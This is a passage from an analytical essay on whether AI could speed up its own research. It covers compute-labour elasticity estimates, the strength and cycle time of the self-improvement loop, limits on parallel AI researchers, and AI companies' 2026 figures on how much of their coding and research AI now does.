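Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments the size of the largest training runs instead of units of compute, and estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

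The same spending can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, the largest training runs become 100 times bigger, and wages stay the same. A company responds by spending a larger share of its research budget on compute. If we count units of compute, the price fell and the company bought far more, as we would expect if compute could replace researchers. But a full-size experiment now costs ten times as much, so if we count experiments instead, the company spent a larger share of its budget on them even though their price rose, as we would expect if researchers could achieve little without them.

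The dispute is largely about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. The estimate of 2.58 is more relevant if they do, and the estimate near zero is more relevant if many ideas have to be tried at nearly full size. Developers can already predict some results from very small models, and AI might become better at such predictions than people are. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, the condition for an explosion is the same whether or not researchers can always learn from experiments a thousandth of full size. For the condition to change, experiments would have to keep shrinking relative to the largest models.

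The data can't settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments a company can run, which the estimate near zero depends on, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The other estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

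Even if labour and compute are complements, the limit on how much AI could speed up software progress might be high. According to the online essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed it up about 30-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83. Two and a half years of progress would then take a month. If σ were 0.5 and labour and compute mattered equally, the same supply of researchers would only double the pace. Labour and compute are complements in both cases because σ is below 1, so the size of σ matters more than which side of 1 it falls on.

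Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. This would avoid most of the guesswork about prices and wages, but the results might not hold for the largest models, which few outsiders could afford to test.

### Following one improvement round the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, tried to estimate how strong the loop is now in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They asked whether AI progress has reached self-sustaining acceleration.

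If AI software becomes 1 per cent more efficient, the next models will be more capable. They will add more to research effort, and the extra effort will make software more efficient again. If this second gain is more than 1 per cent, the acceleration sustains itself. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop.

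| Link in the loop | Rough estimate |
|---|---|
| From software efficiency to AI capability | 6.5 |
| From AI capability to research effort | 0.09 |
| From research effort to software efficiency | 1 |
| Whole loop | 0.6 |

The 6.5 depends on the scale used to measure capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On this scale, software has to become roughly 15 per cent more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. The last link has a value of 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. So each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two successive models from Anthropic, differ by one point.

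To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which works out to a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point. Meeting the 15 per cent threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same period.

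Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high, which would put the loop even further below the threshold. Another of their formulas also suggests that 9 per cent is an overestimate. In that formula, the link from capability to research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. With their values, the loop would reach the threshold only if that share were at least half. Companies publish almost no figures on the share, but Cunningham and colleagues believe it is still low.

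The threshold is just as uncertain. They list another estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. With everything else unchanged, this would lower the threshold from 15 per cent to about 7, and the loop would already be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Their calculation is therefore more useful for showing which quantities need measuring than for judging how close AI is to that point.

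They also expect the 9 per cent to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the early models were almost useless for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have been 1 per cent or less at the start, but growth that fast suggests AI's help had become much more valuable.

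An average over 16 points can also hide recent change. If the first eight points had each raised productivity by 3 per cent and the last eight by 15 per cent, the total gain would still be almost fourfold, but the loop would now be at the threshold.

The calculation leaves out a second loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. This loop is slower because companies have to build data centres, but it adds to the software loop and could sustain an acceleration that software alone couldn't.

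### Acceleration that stays narrow or stops early

The software loop only requires AI to get better at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help make algorithms more efficient, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones did not. This is most likely if progress depends on answers that a computer can check, as in programming and much of mathematics. A company's models might then design their successors faster and faster while its customer-service system remained almost as easy to fool as before.

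Narrow progress could still spread. An AI looking for more efficient algorithms might discover a way to learn new tasks from very few examples, which would help with almost any kind of work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

AI is also likely to be better at improving some parts of its own development than others, which could lead to "growth spurts". Suppose that making a model involves two processes, each costing $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million, but making it 100 times cheaper reduces the total only to $50.5 million. Progress is rapid at first, but the total cannot fall below $50 million unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

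A spurt can also end because a process is already close to its limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can make the program at most twice as fast on that chip. But the compute needed to train a model of a given quality has already fallen by large factors and can fall much further.

An acceleration could also stall if better algorithms help only when developers have more compute. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, which is some evidence for a milder version of this. But researchers may have concentrated on large runs because they expected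 to have more compute each year. An AI that had to work with a fixed amount might look for and find different improvements.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain went straight back into research. In practice, developers have to finish a model before it can help make the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, because only a finite number of generations fit into that time and each adds a finite amount, however large.

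Suppose that every generation takes three months. The first improves software 2-fold, the second 4-fold, the third 16-fold and the fourth 256-fold. The average time per doubling falls from three months in the first generation to about 11 days in the fourth, and would keep falling towards zero if the pattern continued. The improvement after a year is still finite, at about 33,000-fold, because only four generations fit into a year.

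Ord proves that in a loop with separate steps, capability reaches infinity in a finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains add up to more than any limit. Generations lasting a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on would meet the condition on time, because they add up to one year. Generations lasting a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on would not, because their total grows without limit. Huge gains in each generation can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

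A minimum generation time would also limit ordinary acceleration. In Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling already takes less than three months, but a major training run can last three months or more. If each generation brought one doubling and took at least three months, doublings would never come more than one and a half times as often as at the start, and the nine doublings would take about 29 months instead of 17. Progress could be faster if each training run produced a larger improvement, if developers found more ways to improve a model without retraining it, or if more efficient training shortened the runs.

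Some loops are much faster than a training run. An AI can rewrite the software around a model, such as its tools and instructions, in seconds, but Ord expects these improvements to run out unless the model itself also gets better. At the other extreme, developing a new way to make chips can take decades.

If there is a minimum generation time, Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress would speed up as AI took over more of the work and generations got shorter. Once generations couldn't get any shorter, progress would continue at a much faster but steady rate, then level off near some limit. An explosion could still compress years of progress into months, since that doesn't require progress to become infinite. But the standard equation leaves out the minimum generation time, which becomes one of the most important things to know about such an explosion.

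Even if A became infinite, the change would not always be dramatic, because that depends on what A measures. An AI that gets 99 per cent of its tasks right makes a mistake about once in 100 tasks. At 99.9 per cent, it makes about one in 1,000, and at 100 per cent, the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite. If A is that average, then A has become infinite, although the AI has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

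### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the loop with a single "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Suppose a small improvement in AI could make later research 3 per cent more productive, but only two-thirds of that gain survives testing and reaches the next model. Suppose the improvement also makes further progress 1.6 per cent harder. The reproduction number is the surviving gain, 2 per cent, divided by 1.6 per cent, or 1.25. The effects of an improvement grow from one generation to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

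In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company that triples its budget might advance very quickly with a reproduction number of 0.5. An extra gain of 1 per cent would add half a per cent in the next generation, a quarter in the one after that, and never more than 2 per cent in total. Another company might have a reproduction number of 1.1 and generations of six months. The effect of an improvement would grow by 10 per cent each generation and take more than three and a half years to double, which would be hard to distinguish from the normal ups and downs of research. Burtsev therefore concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI progress is amplifying itself.

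A reproduction number above 1 does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Burtsev finds, as Ord does, that the length of each cycle of the loop limits the speed of growth. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 50% every six months, however much a company spends. The number can also fall back below 1 as the remaining problems get harder, until a new discovery raises it again.

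Companies also learn from each other. Suppose three companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, and each also gains 0.25 from improvements at each of the other two. The group's number is then 1.1, so progress amplifies itself across the industry even though it would fade inside any single company. This fits Hanson's picture of many companies sharing small innovations better than that of one project outgrowing everyone else. But Burtsev chose the values in the paper's simulations to illustrate such possibilities, and has no direct measurements of the reproduction number for any real company.

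Researchers can't get that measurement from a steep benchmark curve, because the curve doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of more staff and more chips. They would need to know how much each new model speeds up work on the next, how much of that gain reaches the finished product, and how much harder the remaining problems have become. They would also have to track these figures over several generations of models, using records most of which exist only inside the AI companies.

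## Whether many average AI researchers can replace a few brilliant ones

The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. If AI could do their work, a single company could run millions of AI researchers on the computers it already has. Whether they could start an intelligence explosion depends on how much each extra researcher adds, and on whether large numbers can make up for a lack of talent.

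### How many AI researchers one company could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce from tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a person's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. The 500,000 figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million.

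The research organisation Epoch AI, whose method they follow, estimated 7 million "digital workers" in October 2025, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day of human work. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would put the workforce at 80 million. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which would put the workforce between 2.4 million and 24 million.

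Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level AI will need no more computing power to run than today's systems. If a day of expert research took 100 times as many tokens, their estimate of 20 million AI researchers would fall to 200,000, still far more than any AI company employs. The estimate also counts all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, including what it needs to serve customers. If OpenAI set aside a tenth of it for research, it would have 2 million AI researchers.

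A count of tokens doesn't measure the quality of the work, since a model can write half a million tokens and still fail the task. A company could therefore have 20 million AI researchers today without having 20 million experts. Epoch AI's count applies only to tasks that AI can already do.

The workforce could also grow very quickly. The price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, partly because hardware has become cheaper. At those rates, the same budget would pay for 100 times as many AI researchers after between eight months and two years. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

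### Duplicated work and identical copies

The economist Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second research team adds almost nothing if it discovers the same algorithm as the first. By contrast, a company that builds a second identical factory can make twice as many goods.

Suppose a field has 1,000 ideas worth testing, and each researcher picks one at random. A thousand researchers would test about 632 different ideas, and 10,000 would test nearly all of them. Ten times as many researchers would therefore test only about 1.6 times as many ideas. A manager could avoid duplication by giving each idea to one researcher, but then 9,000 of the 10,000 would have nothing to test until someone had more ideas.

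Copies of one model may do worse than people choosing at random, because they tend to choose the same ideas. Suppose an average researcher has a 1 per cent chance of making a certain breakthrough in a year. If a hundred researchers think independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent, but if a hundred copies all get stuck at the same point, it is still 1 per cent. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but says they are much less varied today.

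*From AGI to ASI*, a paper from June 2026, raises the possibility of a stricter limit, which it calls the "Abstraction Barrier." Systems trained mainly on human work may be unable to think beyond the concepts people already have. If so, every copy would have zero chance of making some breakthroughs, and adding copies wouldn't help. The paper treats this as an open question.

### Steps that have to wait for other steps

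Trammell imagines a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding possible improvements, making them and testing them. AI research has similar delays. Training a model involves long chains of calculations, each of which depends on the one before, and researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next.

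Having many AI researchers can save some time. Suppose a project needs five experiments in a row, each lasting a week and each with ten possible results. A small team would take five weeks. A team with enough computers could run every experiment that might be needed, 11,111 in all, in the first week. It would finish five times as fast but use more than 2,000 times as much computing power. This works only if the researchers can design the later experiments before seeing the earlier results.

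*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that reaching an insight takes a sequence of steps, so extra copies of an AI don't help but faster thinking does. An AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such thinking in less than four days. The point about speed is sound, but the claim about copies is too strong, because independent researchers can search for the same insight at once, and the first to find it can tell the rest.

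*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation problems require, to make a narrower argument that some problems, such as physical simulation, need steps in sequence and can't be divided efficiently. Such problems matter, but nobody has shown what share of AI research they make up.

The workforce estimate doesn't distinguish between having more researchers and having faster ones. Twenty million AI researchers working at human speed produce as many tokens a day as 200,000 working 100 times as fast. If the chips could run each copy that quickly, the smaller group would lose less time to steps that must happen in order and would be easier to coordinate.

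### A ceiling on useful researchers

In the standard equation, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether a company has a thousand of them or a billion. Trammell adds a ceiling on useful research effort, which depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is an example. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort these tools can handle.

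Suppose a company has 20 million AI researchers, but its tools let only 1 million work together productively. The other 19 million add nothing. If the workforce then grows tenfold in a year while better tools raise that limit to 2 million, useful effort only doubles.

What happens next depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it keeps up with the workforce, the standard equation still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
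- If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

An r above 1 would therefore no longer be enough for an explosion, but in this model an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion driven by software alone.

AI researchers have advantages here because new copies can start with everything an existing copy knows, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects these advantages to raise the ceiling sharply once, when AI takes over from people. Hardly anyone has tried to measure the ceiling, but the agent groups described earlier, which often failed to pass on a message or test a finished program, suggest that it may still be low with today's systems.

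### How many weak researchers equal a strong one

Cunningham and colleagues write the effective size of an AI workforce as

N = K × C^γ,

where K is the number of AI researchers (strictly, the compute available to run them), C is their capability and γ determines how much a gain in capability is worth in extra copies. They set C equal to e raised to the power of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, earlier research on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer implies that γ is roughly 0.15 to 0.3.

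One extra point on the index then multiplies the effective workforce by e^γ, which is between 1.16 and 1.35, so it has the same effect as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so under the formula one copy of Opus is worth between 11 and about 120 copies of Sonnet. Twenty million copies of Sonnet would equal between about 160,000 and 1.8 million copies of Opus.

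These exchange rates are very uncertain, because the range for γ combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. γ also depends on the scale used for capability. If C were e raised to twice the index score, γ would be half as large for the same models. A small γ therefore doesn't show that ability matters less than the number of researchers.

The formula also assumes that enough copies can make up for any lack of ability. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects that this implies something implausible, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

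Whether many average AI researchers can plausibly replace a few brilliant ones depends on the task. Suppose one in 10,000 of an average AI researcher's ideas is a major advance. Twenty million researchers with one different idea each would then produce 2,000 major advances, along with almost 20 million failures. Even a quick test that kept every good idea and rejected 99 per cent of the bad ones would leave about 200,000 bad ideas, or 100 for each good one. If a further test takes minutes, as when researchers try to make a small program run faster, a company can test all the remaining ideas. If each test requires a large training run, the company can run very few and needs somebody who can tell which ideas are worth testing.

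This is the same problem that curl's maintainers had with bug reports, except that the company produces the reports it has to review. Average AI can replace brilliant researchers where good ideas are rare but easy to recognise. Where the scarce skill is judging what to try, its own judgement would have to improve first.

If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, it is harder to start an intelligence explosion with average AI. But Chan and colleagues point out that each gain in capability would then add more to research than their equation assumes. The true r could therefore be higher, and progress could speed up more once AI became good enough.

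### Cheaper copies and abler copies

Tadepalli replaces the single measure of the workforce with a large set of research tasks, all of which are necessary. AI's capability is the share of these tasks it can perform, and its efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) similarly emphasises the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks.

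Adding more copies of an AI eventually stops helping unless the AI can also do more of the tasks. Suppose AI can do half the tasks, and the company adds an unlimited number of copies. The human researchers can all move to the other half, but the pace of their work there limits overall research. In Tadepalli's main example, research capacity can then reach at most about 6 times what the people could achieve alone. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. These limits are high enough for a dramatic one-off speed-up, but progress can't keep accelerating unless the share of tasks that needs humans keeps shrinking.

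Suppose AI learns more tasks but still needs as much compute to do each one. A company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to run AI equivalent to 9,000 more. However many tasks AI learns, the humans and AI together can't exceed the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, because the same compute has to cover more work.

The conditions for an explosion use λ and β from the standard equation, where λ is the effect of extra research effort and β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. When the level of AI technology rises by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent. The elasticity σ now measures how well extra work on one research task can make up for too little on another. An explosion requires both

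λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

In words, AI labour must grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas, and the human-only tasks must shrink fast enough not to hold research back. Dividing each left-hand side by its right-hand side gives two separate returns:

r_E = λη / β for efficiency, and r_C = λμ / [(1 − σ)β] for capability.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the smaller of r_C and r_E, which has to be above 1. If r_C is 3 but r_E is 0.8, progress eventually slows down.

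Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so both conditions hold, the first only just. Lowering the return to efficiency by about 6 per cent would be enough to prevent an explosion. Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values:

| Returns above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
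| Neither | 7% |

The 49 per cent figure depends on the ranges that Tadepalli chose for very poor data, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations.

The model counts doing a task better as an efficiency gain, so it treats one outstanding piece of work as equal to several adequate ones. It therefore doesn't show that companies mainly need more copies, or that average ones would do. Because of this assumption, the objection about Radford and the students also applies to each task, such as choosing a research direction. Tadepalli acknowledges this but finds the assumption easier to accept for single tasks than for research as a whole.

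The capability estimate relies on the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, and assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length. On that assumption, each doubling of the length automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. But judging whether an idea is promising may take an expert ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. The estimate also leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

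### An explosion made of many minds

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea of a single machine improving itself until it surpasses everyone. They expect any explosion to come from billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Language let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could record grain without understanding how the whole economy worked.

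Evans and colleagues also cite their own research on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers had rewarded the models only for correct answers, but the models began to produce internal debates, questioning and correcting their own reasoning from different points of view. Strengthening these debates made the models more accurate on hard problems.

The scribe is a good example of ordinary people achieving something extraordinary together, but the scribe followed a known procedure, while researchers have to find out which procedure works. The debate experiments show that varied viewpoints help a capable model, but they don't show that a million weak models can match a strong one. The history also fits Trammell's ceiling rather well, because societies took a very long time to develop the institutions that let many people work together. Agents may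 develop theirs faster, but Evans and colleagues say that almost none of the research on human teams has yet been applied to AI reasoning.

They also use "intelligence explosion" differently. They say one is, in a sense, already here, and they count language as an earlier one. Neither has compressed years of AI progress into months, so their article is a better argument about what form an explosion would take than about whether one will happen.

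### Brilliant individuals and teams in human science

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset thought that experimental science owed much of its progress to mediocre people, while Isaac Newton credited the giants on whose shoulders he stood. *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) compared the two views using almost 870,000 papers from 2003. If Ortega was right, the most important papers should draw on middling work as much as other papers do.

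Bornmann and colleagues found that in all four broad fields of science, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers cited earlier top papers more than less successful papers did. They found much the same when they looked only at references to papers from 2002, whose later fame the citing researchers couldn't have known.

This favours Newton's view only modestly. Many of the papers that top papers cited had medium impact, and nobody knows whether the top papers could have existed without them. Citations also don't record much of the technical help that experiments need. The difference was much smaller in the physical sciences, which included computer science. A highly cited paper also doesn't require a brilliant author. If thousands of average researchers each try something different, a few will find something important by luck, and later researchers will cite them.

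Evans and colleagues cite research on the growing dominance of teams in producing knowledge, which seems to favour having many researchers, but human teams often succeed because their members know different things. A biologist, a statistician and a programmer can do together what none could do alone, while three copies of a model all know the same biology, statistics and programming. One copy may already provide some of a team's breadth, which makes the second and third less valuable.

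Past teams may be a poor guide anyway. *AI and the Research Team*, by Fourie, models two opposite effects of AI on team size. In Fourie's model, AI makes projects cheaper, so laboratories expand, but it also takes over tasks that team members used to do. Team size can therefore rise and then fall as AI improves. This result is theoretical, though Fourie notes that individual mathematicians working with AI already produce research-grade results.

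### How to test whether numbers are enough

Trammell proposes having larger and larger groups of agents work for a fixed period on the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, faster to train. Researchers could see how large a group gets before extra agents only repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. Running a smaller group of more capable agents on the same budget would also show how many copies of a weak model equal one copy of a strong one.

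METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposes a related measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget above which people become more cost-effective than AI at improving something. On NanoGPT, METR estimates that each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If AI agents are cheaper for the first few improvements but people are cheaper for later ones, more attempts eventually stop making up for less skill.

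NanoGPT suits large numbers of agents unusually well, because they can test each idea quickly and measure the result exactly. If extra agents soon stopped helping there, they would probably help even less with full-size models. If they kept helping, it would still be unclear whether they could choose the few ideas worth a training run of several months.

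## What AI companies measure about their own speed

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published figures on how much AI contributes to their research, but the figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. Lines of code and hours of agent time measure activity, while the share of tasks that AI finishes without help measures autonomy. Productivity is the amount of useful work a researcher gets done, and the pace of progress is how quickly the models improve. If a company has too few chips to test its extra ideas, activity and autonomy could rise a lot without its models improving any faster.

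### Counting code and agents

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company approved, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines a day to the company's shared code as in 2024. OpenAI's president has said that AI writes 80 per cent of that company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*.

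Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. If an engineer who would once have solved a problem in 50 lines now accepts 200 from an AI, that counts as a fourfold increase. The two figures also seem hard to reconcile. If each engineer produced eight times as much code as in 2024 and people wrote the remaining 20 per cent, each would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before, yet one employee had written none for about five months. Anthropic explains that the 20 per cent includes automatically generated code, and that its records miss some of Claude's work.

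OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) concentrates on agents. Until June, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the top tenth of users each used more than about $7,000.

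The 3.1 workdays are days of running time, though Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described them as days of "research output". An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment counts as a full workday. The spending figure can also rise without extra work. OpenAI's chart shows the median researcher's daily spending rising from around $150 in June and July to roughly $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a higher price per token might explain part of the increase.

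OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had risen 100-fold. This figure has a similar limitation, because it measures what OpenAI puts into AI coding but not what it gets out. The share could also still be small, since a rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would be 100-fold.

### How much AI does without help

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research and development AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This measure is a better sign of automation than the share of code written by AI, because a person may have planned, corrected and tested that code.

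The 26 per cent still depends on what Anthropic counts as a piece of work. Suppose AI finishes 26 out of 100 tasks alone, each of which would have taken a person ten minutes, and the other 74 take a person a day each. AI has then taken over 26 per cent of the tasks but less than 1 per cent of the hours.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but people were still involved. According to an October article in Decrypt, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

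OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced.

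Anthropic tried to measure judgement directly. It took 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, picked between Claude's suggestion and what the researcher actually did next. It picked the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

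However, Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20 per cent of the time. On these figures, Claude would give the better suggestion more than half the time only if more than two-thirds of a researcher's choices were poor.

Agents did much better once people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers. Anthropic tested whether a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, but the agents' method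 did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Inventing a general training method seems harder still. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found that recent models achieved at most 15 per cent of the gain from a method invented by people.

### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose coding takes up 40 of every 100 hours of research, and AI makes it eight times faster. The coding now takes 5 hours and everything else still takes 60, so the whole takes 65 hours and research is about 1.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If coding makes up a share s of the work and becomes k times faster, research as a whole becomes

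1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as fast.

| Coding's share of research time | Coding 8 times faster | Coding instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 40% | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 60% | 2.1 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 3.3 times | 5 times |

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Coding eight times faster would explain all of that gain only if coding had taken up about 86 per cent of their time. Perhaps AI also sped up other parts of their work, or perhaps the answers were too high. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

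Speeding up one part of the work can also create a backlog at the next. Human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as it did at the company that told its developers to double their output. Agents can remove bottlenecks too. Several OpenAI teams have held sessions to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance has fallen as researchers take these problems to agents, and one team has stopped holding the sessions.

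Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's developer interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would never have assigned someone to the job for that long, so it isn't four years ahead because of the fixes. Their value depends on how much trouble the errors were causing.

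Outside AI companies, AI has increased coding much more than it has increased finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by 30 per cent, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Downloads did not rise to match. Amdahl's law would give the 30 per cent increase if coding made up about 36 per cent of the work behind a release and nothing else got faster. Developers might also be writing code that adds little to their products, or starting projects that they never finish. Researchers at AI companies can use a program before it is released, so these companies may benefit more from the extra code.

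### AlphaEvolve's small loop

In 2025, Google DeepMind used Gemini models to make Gemini's own training slightly faster, and measured the gain. Its system AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in a paper of the same name, uses Gemini models to write variations on a program, runs and scores each one automatically, and builds on the best. AlphaEvolve improved a kernel, a small program that performs a basic operation on a chip, which Google used in training Gemini. The kernel became 23 per cent faster on average, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

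Gemini had therefore helped to shorten the training of Gemini, which counts as recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. In a three-month training run, the saving would be less than a day. Judging by the two percentages, the kernel accounted for about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 per cent. To continue the self-improvement, AlphaEvolve would have to find savings in other parts of the process.

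Anthropic's own test of this skill produces a far larger number. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading these results as a speed-up of real training, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The results do show that models quickly became much better at this kind of task, and the comparison with a person is fair because both start from the same code.

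### When METR timed programmers

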